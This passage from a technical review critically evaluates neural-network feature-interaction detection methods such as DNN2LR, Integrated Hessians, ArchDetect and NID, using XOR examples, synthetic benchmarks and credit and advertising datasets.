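### Irregularities in the table

The average scores separate the two groups of functions, but the individual scores do not. For XOR, the four scores in the samples (0,1) and (1,0) lie between 0.0002 and 0.0007, while OR's scores go up to 0.0008, so no single threshold would accept all the XOR scores and reject all the OR scores.

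The scores for XNOR are on average almost five times those for XOR. Negating a function only reverses the sign of its gradients, and squaring removes the sign, so a network for XOR and its exact negation would have identical scores. The gap must come from differences between the two trained networks. The gap between XOR and OR is not much larger, at a factor of about nine. Liu and colleagues report one table of scores and no variation between training runs, so we cannot tell how much of either gap is due to chance.

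The scores in the table are also inconsistent with the printed definition. Each feature appears in exactly two samples. The average gradient lies halfway between their two gradients, so both samples are equally far from it and must have the same score under the definition. But XNOR's first field, for example, is 0 in both (0,0) and (0,1), and its scores there are 0.0322 and 0.0030. Across the four functions, the two scores differ in 13 of the 16 such pairs. For XOR and XNOR, the larger score in each pair is between 3.5 and 21 times the smaller.

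Unequal numbers of copies of the four samples would shift the averages and could make paired scores differ, but they cannot explain this table. If they were the cause, the product of a field's scores at (0,0) and (1,1), divided by the product of its scores at (0,1) and (1,0), would be the same for both fields. The two fields' ratios are 71 and 24 for XNOR, and about 91 and 235 for XOR.

More likely, the scores come from the other version of the formula, which averages the gradient over a whole field. With that version, two samples that share a feature can have different scores. If Liu and colleagues used it here, the table does not test the score they define, and some values may reflect main effects.

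### How saturation shrinks the scores

Differences in the networks' confidence could produce gaps of this size. Because Liu and colleagues differentiate the probability p instead of the logit, every gradient contains the factor p(1 − p), and the score squares it. The squared factor is 0.0081 at p = 0.9 and 0.000098 at p = 0.99, so the same logit gradients give a score 83 times smaller in the more confident network.

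Networks with a prediction AUC of 1.0 can differ in how confident they are. XOR has two positive and two negative samples, so the AUC reaches 1.0 as soon as both positives have a higher output than both negatives, even if the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49. One network may have stopped training soon after that point, and another much later.

A simple model shows the effect. Let each embedding be −1 or 1 instead of 0 or 1, and let the logits be

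AND: c(e₁ + e₂ − 1),

XOR: −c · e₁e₂,

where a larger c means a more confident network. Both have a prediction AUC of 1.0 for every positive c. The lowest probability that either assigns to a correct answer is σ(c).

| c | Lowest probability of a correct answer | Mean score, AND | Mean score, XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.0029 | 0.0387 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.0053 | 0.0441 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 0.0023 | 0.0184 |
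| 4 | 98.2% | 0.0006 | 0.0050 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0001 | 0.0011 |

At equal confidence, the XOR score is 8 to 13 times the AND score, so the score does depend on the function. But an AND network at c = 2 scores almost five times as high as an XOR network at c = 5. Going from c = 4 to c = 5 divides the XOR score by 4.5, a factor nearly as large as the gap between XNOR and XOR in the published table. Without the networks' probabilities, one cannot separate the effect of the function from that of confidence.

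Differentiating the logit would make this a much cleaner test of linear separability. In the model, the logit for AND is additive, so its score would be exactly zero. The score for XOR would be c², which grows with training instead of shrinking. A real network could still learn a non-additive logit for AND, because training doesn't guarantee the simplest solution.

Saturation can also occur inside the network, where using the logit does not help. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) points out that one part of a network can level off on its own, so that its gradient is close to zero even though its output depends heavily on its input.

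If a trained XOR network is flat around all four samples in this way, every gradient is close to zero, and so is every interpretation inconsistency. DNN2LR would then miss the interaction even though the network predicts perfectly.

### Integrated Gradients and cancellation along the path

Adding up gradients along a path solves the problem of flat regions but can fail for another reason. Two hidden units are enough to compute XOR exactly:

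f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 · ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

As x₁ + x₂ goes from 0 to 2, the output rises to 1 at the midpoint and falls back to 0. Integrated Gradients explains the sample (1,1) by following the diagonal from the baseline (0,0). The slope in each input is 1 on the first half of this line and −1 on the second, so the halves contribute ½ and −½ to each attribution, and both attributions are 0. The sample (0,0) also receives 0 for both inputs because it is the baseline.

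By the completeness property, the attributions must sum to f(1,1) − f(0,0) = 0, and because the two inputs play identical roles, both attributions must be zero. Saturation is not the cause, since there is no flat stretch on this line. The attributions would still sum to zero on any other path. Changing x₁ first and x₂ second gives attributions of 1 and −1, and the reverse order gives −1 and 1, so only the order determines which input gets the positive attribution.

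Comparing samples reveals the interaction. At (1,0), the attribution of x₁ is 1, because the output rises steadily from 0 to 1 as x₁ increases. At (1,1), it is 0, although x₁ has the same value. If DNN2LR used these attributions instead of gradient times input, x₁ would have an average attribution of ½ over the two samples and a score of ¼ in each. This version would also work in a network that is flat around the samples, but each attribution would take many gradient evaluations instead of one.

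In large networks, flat stretches of the path cause additional errors. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) splits the path for the image classifier Inception-v3 into a part where the output still changes and a saturated part where it has nearly levelled off. The attributions from the two parts point in quite different directions, and the total resembles those from the saturated part more closely. The attributions from the saturated part must sum to the small change in output there, but they can still be large for individual pixels if the positive and negative ones cancel.

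*Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) also finds that the gradients are higher quality where the logit rises quickly, and proposes concentrating the calculation there. This may reduce noise in the attributions, but it does not make them measure interaction.

### Integrated Hessians on XOR

Integrated Hessians measures how much one input contributes to the attribution of the other, so it can detect an interaction when both attributions are zero. For the two-unit network, one can add up the scores of the units, because the score of a weighted sum of functions is the weighted sum of their scores. With baseline (0,0), ReLU(x₁ + x₂) bends only at the baseline, where the weight αβ in the formula is zero, so it contributes nothing. ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) bends halfway along the line. Once SoftPlus is sharp enough to match ReLU, this unit's score is

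½ × ½ × ln 2 = 0.173.

The first ½ is the position of the bend, and the second comes from x₁ + x₂ changing twice as fast as the position on the line. The factor ln 2 appears because several combinations of α and β lead to the same point. Multiplying by the unit's weight of −2 gives

Γ₁₂ = Γ₂₁ = −0.347.

Each row of the matrix must sum to the corresponding Integrated Gradients attribution, which is zero, so Γ₁₁ and Γ₂₂ are both 0.347.

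Integrated Hessians gives the interaction the right sign, but its size is hard to interpret. Starting from (0,0), each input alone adds 1 to the output, and the interaction subtracts 2, which is the four-point difference. Integrated Hessians assigns each input a main effect of only 0.347, and its two interaction entries sum to −0.693, so the total is still zero.

The size of the interaction score also depends on what the function does between the samples. The formula x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ has the same output as the two-unit network at all four samples, but its interaction score at (1,1) is −0.5, while the network's is −0.347. The four-point difference is −2 for both because it uses only the outputs at those samples. If the inputs are binary, values between 0 and 1 never occur, so there is no reason for a score to depend on them.

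Janizek and colleagues found the same pattern in a trained XOR network. With baseline (0,0), Integrated Gradients attributed 0.0 to each input at both (0,0) and (1,1). At (1,1), Integrated Hessians gave 5.48 for each main effect and −5.48 for each interaction entry. These numbers are larger because the network outputs an unbounded score instead of 0 or 1. The interaction entries are negative because each input raises the output when it is on alone, and turning on the second cancels the increase.

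At (0,0), all entries of the matrix were zero. The interaction entries must also be zero at (0,1) and (1,0), because one input equals its baseline there and the formula multiplies by each input's difference from its baseline. With this baseline, only (1,1) reveals the interaction. Averaging the scores over a dataset will therefore give a weaker result if few samples differ from the baseline in both inputs.

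Janizek and colleagues use the same network to criticize methods that take the Hessian at the sample itself, such as that of Cui and colleagues. The network's output is flat at all four samples, so every entry of that Hessian is zero, and so are the gradients that DNN2LR would use.

Flatness depends on the network, however. The two-unit network has kinks that pass through three of the samples. With SoftPlus and β = 10, its mixed second derivative is 2.5 at (0,0), −5 at (0,1) and (1,0), and −0.0009 at (1,1). The Hessian is nonzero at these samples, but the first three values are proportional to β, and the one at (0,0) has the wrong sign.

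Integrated Hessians can also miss an interaction when its path doesn't pass through the region where the inputs interact. *IG2* (2024) uses the example of max(x₁, x₂), which is the same as OR when both inputs are binary. If x₂ is smaller than x₁ everywhere on the path after the starting point, as on the line from (0,0) to (1, 0.5), the output doesn't respond to x₂, and Integrated Gradients gives x₂ no credit.

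The function bends only where the inputs are equal, and this line touches that region only at the baseline, so the Integrated Hessians score also goes to zero as SoftPlus approaches ReLU. The four-point difference between the same baseline and sample is 1 − 1 − 0.5 + 0 = −0.5. It detects the interaction because it includes the function's value at (0, 0.5), where x₂ is the larger input.

### ArchDetect

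ArchDetect, a method by Tsang and colleagues, scores pairs of inputs directly by their four-point differences. It needs a sample and a baseline, whose values replace 1 and 0. For each pair, it divides the difference by the two inputs' distances from the baseline and squares the result.

With sample (1,1) and baseline (0,0), the score is 1 for AND and OR and 4 for XOR and XNOR. The method needs no derivatives, so it works even where a network is flat, and for any model one can run.

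With more than two inputs, a thorough calculation would average over every way of setting each of the other inputs to its sample or baseline value. For 40 inputs that is 2³⁸, or about 275 billion, settings per pair. ArchDetect uses only two of them:

score = ½ × (squared difference with all other inputs at their sample values + squared difference with all other inputs at their baseline values).

Many of the evaluations serve several pairs, so scoring all 780 pairs of 40 inputs takes 1,642 evaluations in total.

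ArchDetect then merges overlapping pairs into groups. A companion measure, ArchAttribute, scores each group by how much the output changes when the group's inputs move from baseline to sample values and all others stay at the baseline. For XOR this is f(1,1) − f(0,0) = 0, so the strongest possible interaction between two binary inputs gets an attribution of zero. Janizek and colleagues prove that ArchAttribute equals a Group Shapley value, a game-theoretic measure of a group's total contribution, and object to comparing it with interaction scores. The XOR result supports their objection, since it shows that ArchAttribute cannot detect groups and can only describe the effect of those another method has already found.

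Tsang and colleagues tested ArchDetect on four functions of 40 inputs, each either −1 or 1. All inputs were 1 in the sample and −1 in the baseline. The first function is a sum of products. The other three each contain two AND terms, which equal 1 if all their inputs have specified values and −1 otherwise. In the second function, each term covers 20 inputs, which must all match the sample. The third is the same, except that the inputs in one term must match the baseline instead. In the fourth, one term covers 20 inputs and the other covers three, two of which must match the sample and one the baseline. All four functions also include every input's main effect.

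The results are detection AUCs, where 0.5 corresponds to a random ranking of the input pairs. Two-way ANOVA tests for interactions using the average outputs of groups of samples. The Shapley Taylor Index is a variant of the Shapley Interaction Index whose scores sum to the output.

| Method | Products | ANDs of sample values | One AND of baseline values | One AND of mixed values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
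| ArchDetect | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| NID | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Integrated Hessians | 1.0 | not applicable | not applicable | not applicable |
| Two-way ANOVA | 1.0 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Shapley Interaction Index | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Shapley Taylor Index | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

Integrated Hessians does not apply to the three functions with AND terms because these functions have no derivatives. Tsang and colleagues say that it does not apply to ReLU functions either, but they overlook that Janizek and colleagues replace ReLU with SoftPlus.

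The perfect scores follow from how Tsang and colleagues built the functions. In a 20-input AND that requires sample values, the four-point difference for any pair in the term is 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2 when the other 18 inputs are at their sample values. For a pair that does not interact, the difference is zero. ArchDetect always checks this setting, so it cannot rank a non-interacting pair above an interacting one. Tsang and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the functions to suit these two settings and that the other methods were not designed for them.

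The other methods' low scores should also be interpreted with caution. A 20-input AND equals 1 for only one of 1,048,576 input combinations. Random training samples would almost never include that case, so a network could fit them without learning the interaction. NID works from a trained network's weights, so it may have been correct in finding no such interaction in the network. ArchDetect had an easier task because it could query the true function at the one point where AND equals 1.

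The Shapley Interaction Index should have done much better in theory. It averages four-point differences over settings where anywhere from 0 to 38 inputs are at their sample values, with each number equally likely. All 18 other inputs of a term are among them with probability 1/19. For the second function, the exact index is therefore at least 2/19 (about 0.105) for every true pair and zero for every false one, which gives a detection AUC of 1.0. The reported AUC of 0.50 is probably due to the random approximation of the index.

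ArchDetect can miss interacting pairs when an interaction among four or more inputs requires a mixture of sample and baseline values. Suppose a term equals 1 only if inputs 1 and 2 have their sample values and inputs 3 and 4 have their baseline values. ArchDetect finds the pair (1, 2) when the other inputs are at the baseline, and the pair (3, 4) when the others are at their sample values. For the pair (1, 3), input 2 has the wrong value when the others are at the baseline, and input 4 has the wrong value when they are at their sample values, so both differences are zero. The same happens for (1, 4), (2, 3) and (2, 4). The method therefore misses four of the six pairs and reports two separate interactions instead of one.

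Tsang and colleagues assume that such mixtures do not occur. This is plausible for text, where the baseline replaces words with meaningless blanks, because a network is unlikely to learn to respond to a specific combination of words and blanks. It is much less plausible for loan applications, where the baseline may be another applicant whose values are as meaningful as the sample's. The sample can then easily meet two conditions of a rule such as "young, self-employed, no savings and no guarantor" while the baseline meets the other two.

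## Experiments on formulas whose interactions are known

A researcher who generates data from a formula knows which inputs interact. But a network trained on those data may not learn the same interactions, and a detection score describes the network rather than the formula. A false alarm can therefore come from the detector or from a network that learned an interaction the formula lacks. A detector can also miss an interaction that the network didn't learn because it could predict well without it. These experiments test training and detection together, so separating training errors from detection errors takes extra calculation.

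### Fourteen formulas for DNN2LR

Liu and colleagues tested interpretation inconsistency on 14 formulas with three inputs. In each formula, α and β interact with each other, and λ interacts with neither. They drew the inputs at random between 0 and 1, rounded them to two decimal places without binning them, and trained a network on each formula. The table gives each input's average score.

| Formula | α | β | λ |
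|---|---|---|---|
| αβ + λ | 0.0159 | 0.0162 | 0.0034 |
| αβ + λ² | 0.0231 | 0.0149 | 0.0056 |
| αβ² + λ³ | 0.0137 | 0.0193 | 0.0039 |
| α³β² + λ³ | 0.0529 | 0.0527 | 0.0084 |
| α/(1 + 10β) + 1/(0.1 + λ) | 1.2300 | 0.7514 | 0.2281 |
| α/(0.1 + β) + 1/(0.1 + λ) | 2.7073 | 1.3112 | 0.4556 |
| (1 + α²)/(0.5 + β) + λ² | 0.0888 | 0.0743 | 0.0113 |
| ln(1 + 10αβ) + λ | 0.0495 | 0.0523 | 0.0027 |
| ln(1 + 10αβ) + λ² | 0.0591 | 0.0568 | 0.0081 |
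| ln(1 + 10αβ) + e^(1+λ) | 0.0802 | 0.1255 | 0.0156 |
| ln(1 + α)β + λ² | 0.0131 | 0.0141 | 0.0046 |
| e^(1+α)β² + λ | 0.5625 | 0.6897 | 0.1782 |
| e^(1+αβ) + λ² | 0.5151 | 0.4948 | 0.0667 |
| e^(1+αβ) + 10λ | 0.2828 | 0.2931 | 0.0726 |

λ has the lowest score in every row. If the scores had nothing to do with the interactions, this would happen once in about 4.8 million such experiments. The lower of the two interacting inputs' scores is between 2.7 and 18 times the score of λ.

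However, the order is reliable only within a row. In the sixth formula λ scores 0.4556, which is more than α or β scores in ten of the other rows, so no fixed cutoff separates interacting inputs from the rest. Part of the reason is that multiplying a formula by 10 multiplies all its scores by 100. Dividing each score by the variance of the formula's output removes this effect but still doesn't produce a usable cutoff, since λ scores 0.09 in the sixth formula and α scores 0.03 in the last one.

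Lemma 1 guarantees a score of zero for λ only if the network's output is exactly a function of λ plus a function of α and β. Training makes the output approximately right but doesn't directly constrain the slopes. Hidden units combine all three inputs, so the slope for λ jumps wherever a unit switches on or off, and α and β affect where that happens. In αβ + λ, the correct slope for λ is 1 everywhere. If the numbers enter the network directly, without embeddings, a score of 0.0034 means that the slope had a standard deviation of about 0.10. In e^(1+α)β² + λ, the correct slope is also 1, but the standard deviation was about 0.73. That formula's output has 18 times the variance, so the network could make larger errors and still fit well. The variation in the slope is a real interaction in the network, even though λ doesn't interact with the other inputs in the formula.

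The version of the method that averages gradients over a whole field, which gives curved main effects a positive score, does not seem to be a cause here. With that version, λ² would score 0.133 even in a perfect network, but the highest score for λ in the five rows with λ² is 0.067.

Comparing rows shows how much the scores depend on training. The last two formulas contain the same term in α and β, so exact gradients would give these inputs the same scores in both, but the trained networks' scores were about 0.50 in one and 0.29 in the other. In the fifth formula, exact gradients would give 0.011 for α and 0.002 for β, but the table lists 1.23 and 0.75. The term with α and β accounts for only 0.5% of the variance of that output, so a network could learn it badly and still predict the output well. If Liu and colleagues used embeddings here, these could also have changed the scale of the scores.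 Either way, the ranking in this row is correct, but the scores don't measure the interaction in the formula.

The experiment has only three inputs, and so three possible pairs, with only one interaction. It therefore cannot show whether DNN2LR would pair the wrong inputs when there are several interactions. Its results are also averages, whereas DNN2LR applies its threshold to individual samples.

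### Ten functions for Neural Interaction Detection

Tsang and colleagues used a harder test for NID, which uses the network's weights to score pairs of inputs. Their ten functions have ten inputs each and include both pairwise and larger interactions, some of which overlap. F1 comes from earlier work on interaction detection. For the other nine, they drew all inputs independently and uniformly between −1 and 1. Each dataset had 30,000 samples, split equally among training, validation and testing. The networks had four hidden layers of 140, 100, 60 and 20 units.

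Tsang and colleagues compared NID with four other methods. Each method ranked all 45 pairs of inputs, and every pair inside a larger interaction counted as a true one. ANOVA and the hierarchical lasso fit regressions with product terms, and the lasso shrinks most of these terms to zero. RuleFit is Friedman and Popescu's model, and their H-statistic was used to score the pairs. Additive Groves compares the accuracy of two sets of regression trees, one of which cannot combine the two inputs being tested. The table shows detection AUC, which for NID and Additive Groves is the average of ten runs after dropping the best and the worst.

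| Function | ANOVA | Hierarchical lasso | RuleFit | Additive Groves | NID, plain network | NID, with one-input networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.992 | 1.00 | 0.754 | 1 | 0.970 | 0.995 |
| F2 | 0.468 | 0.636 | 0.698 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| F3 | 0.657 | 0.556 | 0.815 | 1 | 0.999 | 1 |
| F4 | 0.563 | 0.634 | 0.689 | 0.999 | 0.85 | 0.996 |
| F5 | 0.544 | 0.625 | 0.797 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
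| F6 | 0.780 | 0.730 | 0.811 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| F7 | 0.726 | 0.571 | 0.666 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| F8 | 0.929 | 0.958 | 0.946 | 0.937 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| F9 | 0.783 | 0.681 | 0.584 | 0.808 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| F10 | 0.765 | 0.583 | 0.876 | 1 | 0.995 | 0.99 |
| Average | 0.721 | 0.698 | 0.764 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

NID averages 0.92 with either kind of network, against 0.87 for Additive Groves and 0.72 for ANOVA. The scores also depend on the function. F2 adapts the formula of F1 to inputs between −1 and 1, and this change alone lowers ANOVA's score from 0.992 to 0.468, slightly worse than a random ranking. ANOVA's product terms cannot represent many interactions that are symmetric around zero. For example, (x₁x₄)² is a strong interaction, but a regression would give the term x₁x₄ a coefficient of zero, because the square is the same for positive and negative products.

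### Main effects that look like interactions, and the reverse

F4 is F3 plus the term (x₁x₄)², and adding that term lowers the plain network's AUC from 0.999 to 0.85. Ten of the 45 pairs in F4 interact. NID must have ranked some non-interacting pairs above some of the nine older interacting pairs, because the AUC would have been at least 0.9 if it had misranked only the new pair.

Tsang and colleagues attribute the errors on F2 and F4 to main effects. About 71% of the variance of (x₁x₄)² comes from the separate curved effects of x₁ and x₄. A plain network models these curves in shared hidden units, where NID wrongly counts the large weights as interactions. Adding a small network for each input raised the AUC to 0.996 on F4 and from 0.79 to 0.85 on F2.

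The same remedy lowered the AUC on F6 from 0.98 to 0.70. F6 contains the term √(x₈² + x₉² + x₁₀²), in which all three inputs interact. When x₁₀ is close to 1 or −1 and the other two are small, this term is approximately

1 + ½x₈² + ½x₉²,

which is additive. Tsang and colleagues plotted what the one-input networks had learned for these inputs and found parabolas with a factor of about ½. The shared network then had little reason to combine the three inputs, and NID gave their pairs low scores. If it ranked the other five true pairs in F6 perfectly, an AUC of 0.70 means that these three ranked above only about 20% of the false pairs on average.

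Whether NID made a mistake here is debatable. About 96% of the variance of the square root comes from its main effects, and its interactions account for less than 0.1% of the total variance of F6. A network can leave out these interactions and predict almost as well, and a low score would then describe that network correctly. The plain network's 0.98 may be partly accidental, because a network that computes three curved main effects in shared units can get high scores for those pairs without having learned the interaction. Checking this would require four-point differences of the trained network, not of the formula.

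F6 also affects the comparison of the two designs. Without it, the average AUC is 0.94 with one-input networks, 0.92 for the plain network and 0.90 for Additive Groves. The type of penalty on the weights matters less. When Tsang and colleagues tried six penalties in a separate comparison with 100,000 samples per function, the average AUC stayed between 0.93 and 0.95.

### A high detection AUC can hide a poor list

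Detection AUC measures the quality of the whole ranking, but a user usually reads only the top. Tsang and colleagues also tested NID on a problem with 1,000 inputs, 950 interacting pairs and 10,000 samples, and reached a detection AUC of 0.984. The other 498,550 pairs do not interact, and on average about 8,000 of them rank above any given interacting pair.

Another of their experiments directly compared NID's list of interactions with the true ones. It used 200 inputs, a binary outcome and products of two to five inputs. NID's list of pairs was 90% correct but contained only 21% of the true pairs. For products of five inputs, its list was 73% correct and contained 30% of the true products. The rival method, Shooter, found all the true pairs, and 87.5% of the pairs on its list were correct. Shooter had the advantage of searching only for products, which is what the data contained. NID missed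 many of the true combinations because the ones it found were always subsets or supersets of one another, whereas many of the true ones were not.

### Removing interactions from simulated data

Janizek and colleagues adapted a test called Remove and Retrain to evaluate Integrated Hessians. The original test evaluates an attribution method by deleting the inputs it ranks highest, retraining the network and measuring how much worse the network predicts. Deleting both inputs of a pair would not work for interactions, because it would also delete their main effects. In x₁ + x₂ + 0.1x₃x₄, only x₃ and x₄ interact, but deleting x₁ and x₂ raises the error more.

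They therefore removed interactions from the outcome instead of the inputs. Each outcome was a weighted sum of 20 terms, one for each of 20 pairs chosen at random from ten normally distributed inputs. All terms in a dataset had the same form, which was tanh(xᵢ + xⱼ), cos(xᵢ + xⱼ), xᵢxⱼ, the maximum or the minimum. To remove an interaction, they multiplied its term by random noise with mean zero. For example, removing the first pair from

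0.5 · g(x₁, x₂) + 0.3 · g(x₁, x₃)

gives ε · 0.5 · g(x₁, x₂) + 0.3 · g(x₁, x₃), where ε is a new random number for each sample. The sooner a method picks the largest terms, the faster the error of the retrained network rises.

This procedure still removes main effects unless the terms are products. For instance, main effects account for at least 73% of the variance of the maximum of two standard normal inputs. The bias is limited because all terms in a dataset have the same form, so the term with the largest weight also has the largest interaction. But the test cannot show whether a method would report a strong main effect as an interaction, as the plain networks did on F4.

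Integrated Hessians raised the error faster than the plain Hessian, NID and contextual decomposition, a method that splits each layer's output into contributions from chosen inputs. In the main text of their 2020 paper, Janizek and colleagues write that Integrated Hessians beat all existing methods on all five forms, but in the appendix they report a tie with an approximation of the Shapley Interaction Index, which takes far more computation. NID was also at a disadvantage because it gives one ranking for the whole dataset. They therefore removed the same term from every sample when testing NID, while with the other methods they could remove a different term from each.

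### Rank correlations with the true interactions

In a second test, Janizek and colleagues compared the scores directly with the formula. They used all ten pairs of five normally distributed inputs, with coefficients that went from 10 down to 1 in size and alternated in sign. One dataset used products, and the other used maxima and minima. The networks explained over 99% of the variance. The table shows rank correlations between the scores and the true interactions, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. "Overall" compares average absolute scores, and "per sample" compares the scores within individual samples.

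| Method | Products, overall | Products, per sample | Maxima and minima, overall | Maxima and minima, per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | 1.000 | 0.991 | 1.000 | 0.313 |
| Shapley Interaction Index | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 0.271 |
| Hessian at the sample | 1.000 | 0.008 | 1.000 | −0.086 |
| NID | 0.855 | – | 0.878 | – |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.794 | 0.002 | −0.285 | 0.000 |

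The plain Hessian did as well as Integrated Hessians at ranking interactions over the whole dataset. These networks used tanh, a smooth activation function, so they avoided the problem of zero second derivatives.

The large gap for products within samples comes mostly from a difference in units. The mixed derivative of 10x₁x₂ is 10 in every sample, while the term can be positive or negative depending on the inputs. The Hessian therefore gives the right coefficients but does not correlate with the terms. Multiplying each derivative by the two inputs would recover the terms exactly. The appendix describes the baseline as inputs times Hessian, but a correlation of 0.008 suggests that Janizek and colleagues used the Hessian alone.

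The correlation of 0.313 for maxima and minima shows a limit of Integrated Hessians itself. As in the earlier example of max(x₁, x₂), the line from a baseline of zeros to the input does not cross the bend, so Integrated Hessians would give the exact formula an interaction score of zero in nearly every sample. The trained network rounds off the bend, which makes its second derivatives nonzero near the baseline, so the perfect overall ranking depends on how the network smooths the formula.

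Janizek and colleagues also checked that the scores depend on what the network has learned. The correlation with the original scores fell to 0 when they gave the network random weights or trained it on shuffled outcomes.

### A comparison from 2025

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *ORACLE*, avoid the gap between formula and network by judging methods against the network's own interactions. They split the network's output into a mean, main effects, pair interactions and a remainder, and define a pair's true strength as the typical size of its interaction. Their method, ORACLE, sorts each input into a few bins and fits tables of main effects and pair interactions to the network's predictions. They compared it with five methods based on Shapley values, including DS-Int, which derives its interaction scores from gradient-based attributions with several baselines.

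Kim and colleagues scored the top of each ranking with NDCG@5, the sum of the true strengths of the first five pairs, weighted towards higher positions and divided by the best possible total. The first row of the table uses a known formula with five binary inputs. The next two use measurements of aerofoil noise and a simulated robot arm. For the last two, they condensed the internal features of an image model and a text model to eight numbers each. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

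| Data | ORACLE | DS-Int | Best of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known formula | 1.00 (1.00–1.00) | 0.87 (0.76–1.00) | 1.00 |
| Aerofoil noise | 0.91 (0.69–1.00) | 0.75 (0.48–0.98) | 0.80 |
| Robot arm | 0.99 (0.93–1.00) | 0.81 (0.58–0.96) | 0.94 |
| Image features | 0.72 (0.56–0.88) | 0.93 (0.78–1.00) | 0.90 |
| Text features | 0.81 (0.62–1.00) | 0.92 (0.79–1.00) | 0.96 |

The gradient-based method came last of six on the known formula, fourth on aerofoil noise and fifth on the robot arm, but first on image features and third on text features. Kim and colleagues attribute the reversal to the bins, because a constant value per bin works well for separate physical quantities but poorly for features that each mix many properties of an image or a text. The confidence intervals of ORACLE and DS-Int overlap or touch in every row, so their order is uncertain. The comparison does not include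 DNN2LR, NID or Integrated Hessians, and DS-Int's results may not apply to them.

ORACLE also has an advantage because it estimates the same decomposition that defines the correct answer. On the aerofoil data, a simpler variant that averages the network's predictions separately for each pair reached 0.99, and the full method reached 0.91. Because the network is the standard, a high value means that a method describes the network accurately. For the four datasets without a known formula, it does not show whether the interactions exist outside the network.

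## Credit and advertising data: adding detected interactions to simpler models

The true interactions in a bank's loan records or an advertiser's click logs are unknown, so researchers cannot compute a detection AUC for such data. Instead, they add the detected interactions to a model that cannot form interactions by itself, usually a logistic regression, and measure how much its predictions on new data improve.

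### Prediction results for DNN2LR

Liu and colleagues (2020) ran DNN2LR on six datasets. Employee comes from an Amazon competition on employee access, Criteo records clicks on advertisements, Allstate and BNP contain insurance claims, and RW1 and RW2 come from the team's own work in finance. On all six, a neural network predicts better than a logistic regression, which they take to mean that the data contain interactions. The results therefore don't show how the method behaves on data without interactions.

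The table gives prediction AUC in percent. "Trees" is a logistic regression whose cross features come from boosted decision trees. The last two columns show results for logistic regressions with the cross features that AutoCross and DNN2LR selected.

| Dataset | Fields | Logistic regression | Network | Trees | AutoCross | DNN2LR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | 9 | 86.75 | 87.85 | 87.57 | 89.42 | 89.58 |
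| Criteo | 39 | 78.51 | 79.95 | 79.53 | 80.36 | 80.48 |
| Allstate | 130 | 86.10 | 86.60 | 86.46 | 86.41 | 86.72 |
| BNP | 132 | 73.32 | 74.08 | 74.23 | 74.73 | 75.48 |
| RW1 | 193 | 72.36 | 74.60 | 74.67 | 74.81 | 75.26 |
| RW2 | 358 | 78.16 | 79.68 | 79.43 | 79.39 | 79.91 |
| Average | | 79.20 | 80.46 | 80.32 | 80.85 | 81.24 |

DNN2LR has the highest AUC on all six datasets, but the differences are small. Out of 10,000 random pairs of one positive and one negative case, it ranks 8,124 correctly on average and AutoCross 8,085. Its lead over AutoCross is 0.14 percentage points on the two datasets with few fields and 0.51 on the other four, where AutoCross has to evaluate thousands of pairs of fields on small batches of data. Liu and colleagues ran DNN2LR ten times with different starting weights and found its lead over the second-best method statistically significant on every dataset.

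The regression also predicts better than the network that supplied its cross features. This is possible because the network only determines which fields to combine. The regression then learns a separate weight for each combination of values directly from the data, and some of these weights can be more accurate than what the network learned.

However, a simpler model can outperform a network without using interactions detected from one. *AutoCross* searches for cross features without a network, and in its original experiments, logistic regression with the selected features beat a plain network on nine of ten datasets. Liu and colleagues report AUCs for AutoCross on Employee and Criteo that are within 0.02 points of the original results, so they do not seem to have put their main competitor at a disadvantage on those datasets.

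The later credit paper by Liu and colleagues uses four datasets, but only PPD, from an online lender, adds new evidence. One of the others is BNP again, which they describe as credit scoring although it comes from a competition about insurance claims. The remaining two, both business datasets, have the same numbers of samples and fields as RW1 and RW2. On PPD, DNN2LR reached 76.68%, against 76.06% for AutoCross, 75.81% for the network and 74.56% for plain logistic regression. The averages over the four datasets, in the same order, are 76.87%, 76.25%, 76.04% and 74.60%.

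### Speed and settings

DNN2LR's clearest advantage is speed. In the credit paper, it found its cross features about 10 times as fast as AutoCross on BNP (132 fields), 23 times on the first business dataset (193 fields), 31 times on PPD (327 fields) and 42 times on the second business dataset (358 fields). The advantage grows with the number of fields because the number of pairs grows with the square of that number, whereas DNN2LR's list of candidates grows only in proportion to it. Going from 132 fields to 358 raises the number of pairs from 8,646 to 63,903, but the number of candidates only from 396 to 1,074.

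The AUC stayed fairly stable when Liu and colleagues varied the share of scores that pass the threshold between 5% and 0.5%, and when they kept more than two candidates per field. The Employee dataset was an exception in the 2020 paper. It has only nine fields and about 5,900 validation samples, so only 53 scores would pass a threshold of 0.1%. It also benefited from a longer list of five candidates per field. Keeping the three best sets of cross features at each stage of the selection step, instead of one, raised the AUC by at most 0.05 points.

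This stability is convenient for users. It may arise because the same strong interactions rank highest at every threshold, or because many different lists work about equally well in the regression. In the second case, the exact ranking would matter little.

### The missing control

The selection step can discard false candidates, so AUC can improve even if the candidate list is inaccurate. Suppose 100 of the 8,646 pairs in BNP are useful. A random list of 396 pairs would contain about five of them. A list of the same length with 40 useful pairs would be far better for prediction, even though 90% of it would be wrong.

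Measuring what the gradients contribute would require keeping the regression and the selection step unchanged and replacing only the candidates, for example with equally many random combinations. Neither paper reports such a test. The closest comparison is the 2020 paper's regression with tree-based features. Liu and colleagues set the number of trees equal to the number of cross features that DNN2LR finally selected, but this matches the size of the final set, not the candidate list, and the tree-based features do not go through the same selection step. AutoCross differs from DNN2LR in both its candidates and how it tests them.

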